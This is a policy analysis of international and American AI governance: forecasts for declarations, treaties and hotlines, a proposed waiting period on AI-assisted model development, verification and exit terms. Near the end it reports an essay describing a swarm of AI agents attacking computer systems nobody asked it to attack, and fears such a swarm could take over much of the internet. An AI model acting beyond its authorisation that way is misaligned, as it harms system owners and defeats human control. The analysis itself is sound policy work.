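In this section, a measure wins "nearly all states" if at least 150, including the United States, China and Russia, accept it by the end of 2030. That period includes about two years under the next American president, which matters because much of the recent American resistance began under the current one. The percentages are judgements, and someone who weighed the same cases differently could easily change the larger ones by fifteen points.

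| Measure | Political declaration | Binding treaty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting hospitals and relief work | 65% | 5% | Fairly high |
| No AI in making biological weapons | 60% | 10% | Moderate |
| Human decision on nuclear use | 50% | 5% | Moderate |
| Shared methods of safety testing | 50% | 3% | Low |
| Notice of incidents and hotlines | 45% | 15% | Low |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | 5% | 2% | High |
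| Limits on training | 5% | 3% | Low, because an accident could change it |

Attacking a working hospital is already illegal whether or not software picked the target, and no government claims a right to do it. An AI agreement would only have to restate the law for a new tool, and the main risk is that states would quarrel over wording that seems to refer to a current war. A more useful version would require armies to load the locations of hospitals and aid convoys into any software that proposes targets. This would cost little and might prevent some attacks.

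A promise not to use AI to make biological weapons also adds little between states, since the existing ban applies whatever tools a state uses. A duty to stop developers' models from helping private groups make these weapons would be more valuable, because such groups are a danger to every government. It would be hardest on companies that publish models for anyone to download, because they can't take a model back. Verification would again raise concerns about proprietary information, which led the United States to reject a proposed way of verifying the biological weapons ban (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

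The United States and China took the first step toward incident notice in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But by mid-November neither side had publicly explained who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

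A hotline favours neither side, though a government may not want to admit that it lost control of a model, or reveal what the model could do. Most other states have no such models, so they would receive warnings and have nothing to report. The relatively high figure for a binding treaty is based on one precedent, the convention on early notice of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted only five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986.

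Governments will probably share general methods for testing AI models but keep their best tests to themselves. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Specific tests are harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains a lot of information about building the weapon, and a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it.

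A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is narrower than the one campaigners often ask for, and armies could keep machines that shoot at missiles or tanks. Similar legal substitutes helped the bans on mines and lasers. But in a war like Ukraine's, soldiers on foot are a large share of the targets, so the ban would still prohibit much of what armies want. A treaty among willing states, without the leading military powers, is much more likely than one that includes them, perhaps 40% by 2030.

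### A human decision on nuclear use

A state whose leaders might die in a surprise attack has the best reason to let a machine launch its missiles. The rule against doing so therefore burdens states with small nuclear forces slightly more, because small forces are easier to wipe out. But these states have a good substitute, which is to authorise officers in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. The Soviet Union built a system to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead, and by most accounts it still left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

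The rule against automatic launchers has no economic cost, and breaking it in secret would be nearly pointless because an automatic launcher deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. A government might still want one to save a few minutes, but a false alarm would then endanger its own country as much as the enemy's.

Nobody could check compliance, because inspectors would need to see how a nuclear power sends its launch orders, which is one of the things it would least want to show a rival. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chance of detection is close to zero, and the rule can survive only because the temptation to break it is also very small.

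The line is clear at the moment of launch but less clear before it. If software reports that missiles will land in eight minutes and recommends a response, a human still decides but has very little chance to question the report. A rule that also covered early warning would address this problem but would probably meet the same resistance as the broader Assembly text of 2025.

Only nine states have anything to change, because the other 141 or more needed for near-unanimity would be promising not to automate weapons they don't have.

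The leaders who matter most have recently come closer to such a statement. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That is broader than what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima but vaguer, since an officer who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning is arguably involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon. On the same day, Trump and Xi held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, which covered nuclear arms. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) acknowledged that the meeting might become a "quickly forgotten photo op".

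The most likely route to near-unanimity is a short statement by these leaders on the launch decision alone, which other states then endorse. The forecast is only 50% because governments also refuse texts for reasons unrelated to their content, such as who proposed them and where. If the statement succeeded, it would change almost nothing about today's nuclear forces, and states would give up almost nothing by accepting it. It would have a modest benefit later if faster missiles and more reliable software made automation tempting, because officers who opposed automation could cite the promise.

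### A waiting period as American law

The other example would change behaviour a great deal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process had been drastically speeding up progress since about the summer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation, covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the pacing of development in general.

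The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competition and pressure from investors.

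A wait costs a company less time than its length suggests, because the old model goes on helping. Suppose the old model makes research s₁ times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it s₂ times as fast. During a wait of w months, the company still gets s₁/s₂ of the work done that it could have done with the new model. It therefore loses

w(1 − s₁/s₂)

months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. So take s₂ = 2 and, for illustration, s₁ = 1.5. A three-month wait then costs 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 months, or about three weeks. If the new model were a much bigger step and made research 4.5 times as fast, the same wait would cost two months. The rule slows companies down most when a new model is a big improvement, which is what Amodei wants. But that is also when breaking the rule pays best.

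Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from a fuller model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In this model, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and are based on the longer wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement.

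That last assumption is generous, since the proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could release six modest improvements and argue that none was significant. An agency could respond by adding up the improvements since the last wait, but it would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game.

Critics who want a much bigger slowdown are unimpressed by the voluntary version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six generations of models remain before AI becomes extremely dangerous. A 14-day delay for each would total only 84 days, and by the formula above the real delay would be shorter.

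As domestic law, the proposal does fairly well on the seven questions. Every frontier American company would wait after its own models, so none would clearly fall behind the others. The government could demand records, protect whistleblowers and fine offenders. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. The evaluators would see valuable secrets, but the companies could sue anyone who leaked them.

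The drawback of waiting is that the United States could lose its lead over China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead. If only American companies waited and nothing else changed, losing three weeks per model would use up that lead after about nine models, and losing two months per model would use it up after three or four. So the United States could stay ahead for a while if it alone accepted a short wait for each model, but not for the many years of slower progress that Lifland thinks safety requires.

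Congress will be more likely to pass such a law once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). But Trump could veto it, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The chance of a legally required wait by the end of 2028 is perhaps one in five, though that forecast is not very firm.

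### The same waiting period between rival states

Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, but not a treaty on waiting periods. He opposes a pause and wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips.

- Access. Evaluators from a rival country with the access of employees could learn how to build the models, and perhaps steal them.
- The trigger. An American agency can decide that a model is significantly better and make the decision stick. Two rival governments would argue about it, each with a reason to call its own models minor improvements.
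- Coverage. A domestic law can regulate companies and leave out the government's own projects. A rival would insist on including military and intelligence laboratories, which are the places where inspectors are least welcome.
- Punishment. No court could fine a state that cheated. The other side could only retaliate, usually by ending its own wait.

Cheating would also be unusually tempting. A state that secretly used each new AI model immediately would gain a lead of up to the full delay with every generation, and the gain would compound if each model helped produce the next one sooner. Discovering this a year later might be too late. Coe and Vaynman's model includes a similar case, in which the cheating state has a good chance of finishing before anyone can respond and no level of detection would preserve the agreement.

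Near-unanimity matters much less here than for the rules on prisoners or hospitals. Only a few states have frontier developers, and an agreement between the United States and China alone could achieve most of the benefit. A treaty with 150 parties would achieve almost nothing if either of these two leaders stayed out. Other states would give up nothing by signing, and their signatures would be useful mainly for stopping companies from moving abroad to escape the wait. The chance that the United States and China will agree to any binding limit on frontier development by 2030 is probably below 10%.

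### Who gains from an equal limit

A rule can set the same terms for both sides and still change the gap between them. Which side benefits depends on the details.

| The same rule for both sides | Who tends to gain |
|---|---|
| Nobody may train a model stronger than the best one today | The follower, which can catch up |
| Each side stops at its present level | The leader, which keeps its advantage |
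| The same cap on computing power for each training run | The side with fewer chips or better methods |
| A wait after any model that beats the best in the world | The follower, which never triggers it |
| A wait after any model that beats its maker's previous best | Neither clearly, while both keep the rule |

The last version, in which each side starts its wait when it finishes its own model, comes closest to neutral because both sides lose time and the seven-month gap need not shrink. It is still not entirely neutral, because the follower can learn from whatever the leader publishes while the leader waits, and the leader gives up more if its new models are the bigger improvements.

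Another problem with a computing cap, Finke points out, is that models would keep improving under it as developers found better data and methods. The side that was better at this would pull ahead, and governments might not know in advance which side that would be. That uncertainty could help an agreement, since neither side could be sure of losing, but intelligence agencies would work hard to remove it.

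Negotiators have three main ways to offset an unequal effect, one of which is compensation. The agencies that enforce the nuclear and chemical treaties also help members with peaceful uses of the technology, and Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe AI applications in the same way. For China the obvious reward would be chips, which the United States restricts. But China would also need chips to race if the deal collapsed, so supplying them would make cheating more attractive. Access to finished models, or lower tariffs, would be safer. The United States has instead tightened its chip export rules, just before the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who said the new curbs could strain relations.

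Another way is to choose the threshold carefully. A cap slightly above the leader's current models would give the follower some room to grow without letting it overtake the leader. A limit that applied only to training runs costing billions of dollars would not affect companies in most states, so those states would have no economic reason to object.

The third is to move in small simultaneous steps. Both sides could adopt a 14-day wait on the same date and lengthen it only if the first round went well. Each would risk only a couple of weeks per model while finding out whether the other side could be trusted. Small steps reduce the gain from cheating, but they slow AI down very little at first, and AI may advance too fast for many rounds.

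### What monitors could check

Wasil and colleagues examined five international arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and export controls, and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification. Five cases can't establish a general rule, and several bans on less valuable weapons have survived without inspectors. But frontier AI is valuable enough for their conclusion to apply.

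Under the START I treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle big enough to carry an item the treaty limited. Monitors could watch chips enter a known data centre in much the same way. Undeclared sites are a harder problem, as with Iran's secret nuclear programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. They also take time to build, though less than would be ideal. Finke cites about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far and twelve months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt facility, which would use roughly the output of a large power station. But a satellite can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. This distinguishability problem puts AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead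 zone.

Limits on frontier AI therefore differ a lot in how easily outsiders could check them. A limit on building data centres would be the easiest to check. A cap on the computing power in each training run would need monitors or devices inside the buildings. A limit on a model's abilities would need access to the model as well. Amodei's waiting period may be the hardest to check, because a cheat could look exactly like an honest company running safety tests on its new model. Monitors would have to know what the researchers were using the model for.

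Some researchers have proposed a more drastic solution, in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding a key. That would make punishment fast and certain. It would also let a rival shut down systems on which a country's economy and perhaps its army depend, so the conflict between transparency and security would be as severe as possible. Finke hopes for a mechanism of this kind but assumes that it won't exist, and that states would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Britain gave up expanding bullets partly to protect its reputation. Nothing in the history of arms control suggests that concern for reputation alone could keep states to a limit that requires them to give up so much.

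Amodei calls evaluators inside the companies the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. They could also help verify agreements between states, but probably only in a restricted form. Each country might first place its own evaluators in its own companies and let the other side test a small part of their findings. The superpowers did something similar in 1987 when they agreed to let each other's inspectors watch the gate of one missile factory. An American law requiring evaluators inside companies would help prepare for this, because it would show what they need to see and what they don't.

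### How states would leave

Governments are more willing to join a treaty they can leave, especially when nobody knows what AI will look like in three years. Finke studied how a cap on AI training could end, assuming that NATO's members and China had signed it. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

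Finke compares several ways of relaxing the cap:

- A fixed end date is clear and familiar. But developers who expect the cap to end can stockpile chips and plan their largest runs for the day after.
- A panel of experts could judge when AI was safe enough. This tracks the danger better, but a government may distrust the experts or weigh unemployment and extinction differently from them.
- Any state could withdraw after extraordinary events. This protects its sovereignty, though states can end up quarrelling over whether a withdrawal was valid, as they did over North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty.
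- The treaty could include no way of relaxing the cap, in which case states would generally need everyone's consent to end it.

Finke recommends a cap that would hold for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. States could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances, and would have to give four months' notice. That notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts to build a data centre. Four months would let a signatory leave in time to stay ahead. This is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

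This design is sensible if outsiders are the main threat, but it protects less well against a signatory that plans to leave. Four months is more than half of the American lead, and a government could spend the notice period and the months before it preparing quietly. The states that left the mine ban gave six months' notice, but a mine ban doesn't stop anyone from training soldiers in the meantime. An AI treaty might need to keep its limits and monitors in place until the notice period ended, so that the other side could watch the preparations and match them.

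Finke also puts accuracy about the danger ahead of ease of verification when choosing how a cap should end. That might be right between friendly states, but if rivals' experts can interpret the condition for ending the cap differently, each side will have a reason to accuse the other of bad faith. A fixed expiry date with a vote on renewal is cruder but probably safer between rivals.

### Do easy agreements lead anywhere?

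The measures most likely to win nearly all states would also change the least, so Downs and colleagues' objection about depth applies to all of them. A unanimous declaration on hospitals or nuclear launches might only record what governments already intended. If diplomats celebrated it, the public could come to think that someone had dealt with AI.

Supporters reply that easy agreements build habits of cooperation and channels of communication. Officials who have exchanged warnings about a minor incident will know whom to call about a serious one. Shared testing methods would give negotiators a common vocabulary for a later limit on capabilities. The early bans on gas and explosive bullets helped later negotiators, which gives this argument some historical support.

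The counterargument is that a weak regime can stay weak. The biological weapons ban still has no inspectors after more than fifty years, and the CCW still decides by consensus. Opponents can also use a weak agreement as a reason not to negotiate a stronger one, as Russia and the United States do when they argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

Some weak agreements have led to stronger ones and others have stalled, and the design of the first agreement seems to affect which happens. The old bans on bullets and gas helped because they stated a simple prohibition that later delegates could extend. The biological weapons ban and the CCW got stuck because any change needed the agreement of states that were content with things as they were. So an AI agreement that starts out weak should at least have permanent staff, a review date and a way to add rules without unanimity. An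 incident channel with trained people at both ends would be a better start than another declaration of principles. If the powers refuse even those features, campaigners should assume that the agreement will stay weak.

Diplomats and ministers can handle only so many negotiations, and if they work for a year on a declaration about hospitals, they have less time for frontier AI. For the most dangerous systems, a small agreement between two or three governments is probably a better use of their time than a near-unanimous one.

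### Fear of a shared disaster

States might accept a limit that made them give up something valuable if they thought that the alternative could destroy them all. In the earlier example of two rivals, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each, and building a weapon alone was worth 4. Now suppose that building also brings a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that lowers both sides' payoffs by 20. Building alone is then worth an average of 4 − (0.1 × 20) = 2, which is less than the 3 from restraint. Neither side would want to cheat on a limit that the other was keeping, even if nobody could punish cheating.

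Fear alone still wouldn't make either side stop first. If its rival is building anyway, a state gets 1 − 2 = −1 by joining in and 0 − 2 = −2 by holding back. Both governments also have to share the fear, because one that put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred would value building alone at 3.8 and go ahead.

The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Almost every state joined it, although the chemicals were useful and widespread. The protocol had three advantages that frontier AI lacks: industry could develop substitutes, poorer countries got more time to comply and, later, funding, and no great power depended on the chemicals for its defence.

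In 2026 American officials talked about both the shared danger and the race. Bessent described the new dialogue with China as a way to guard against common risks and keep "human judgment firmly in command". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports his view that the two countries must work together to reduce the dangers. But in June he had said that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this cares a great deal about its relative position and will refuse any limit that might make it lose the lead.

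*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has called for the technology to develop under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

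Coordination would slow the United States, as the leader, more than China, so we would expect the two countries to take these positions even if neither were afraid. Statements against a speaker's own interest would be better evidence of fear. Amodei's call for a slowdown is closer to that, because Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and would have to obey the law he wants. But Anthropic isn't a government, and even Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

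An accident could change this. Amodei's September essay describes a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, a rival company, that attacked computer systems nobody had asked it to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel two weeks after he published the essay. Officials had presumably been preparing the summit for months, so the timing doesn't show that the essay or the attack led to the agreement.

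If a much worse accident harmed both countries, and both attributed it to a loss of control, the chance of a binding limit between them might rise from under 10% to about one in three. Chernobyl led governments to agree quickly on early warning, but not to give up nuclear power or nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing instead suspected each other of sabotage or carelessness, the same accident could just as easily speed up the race.
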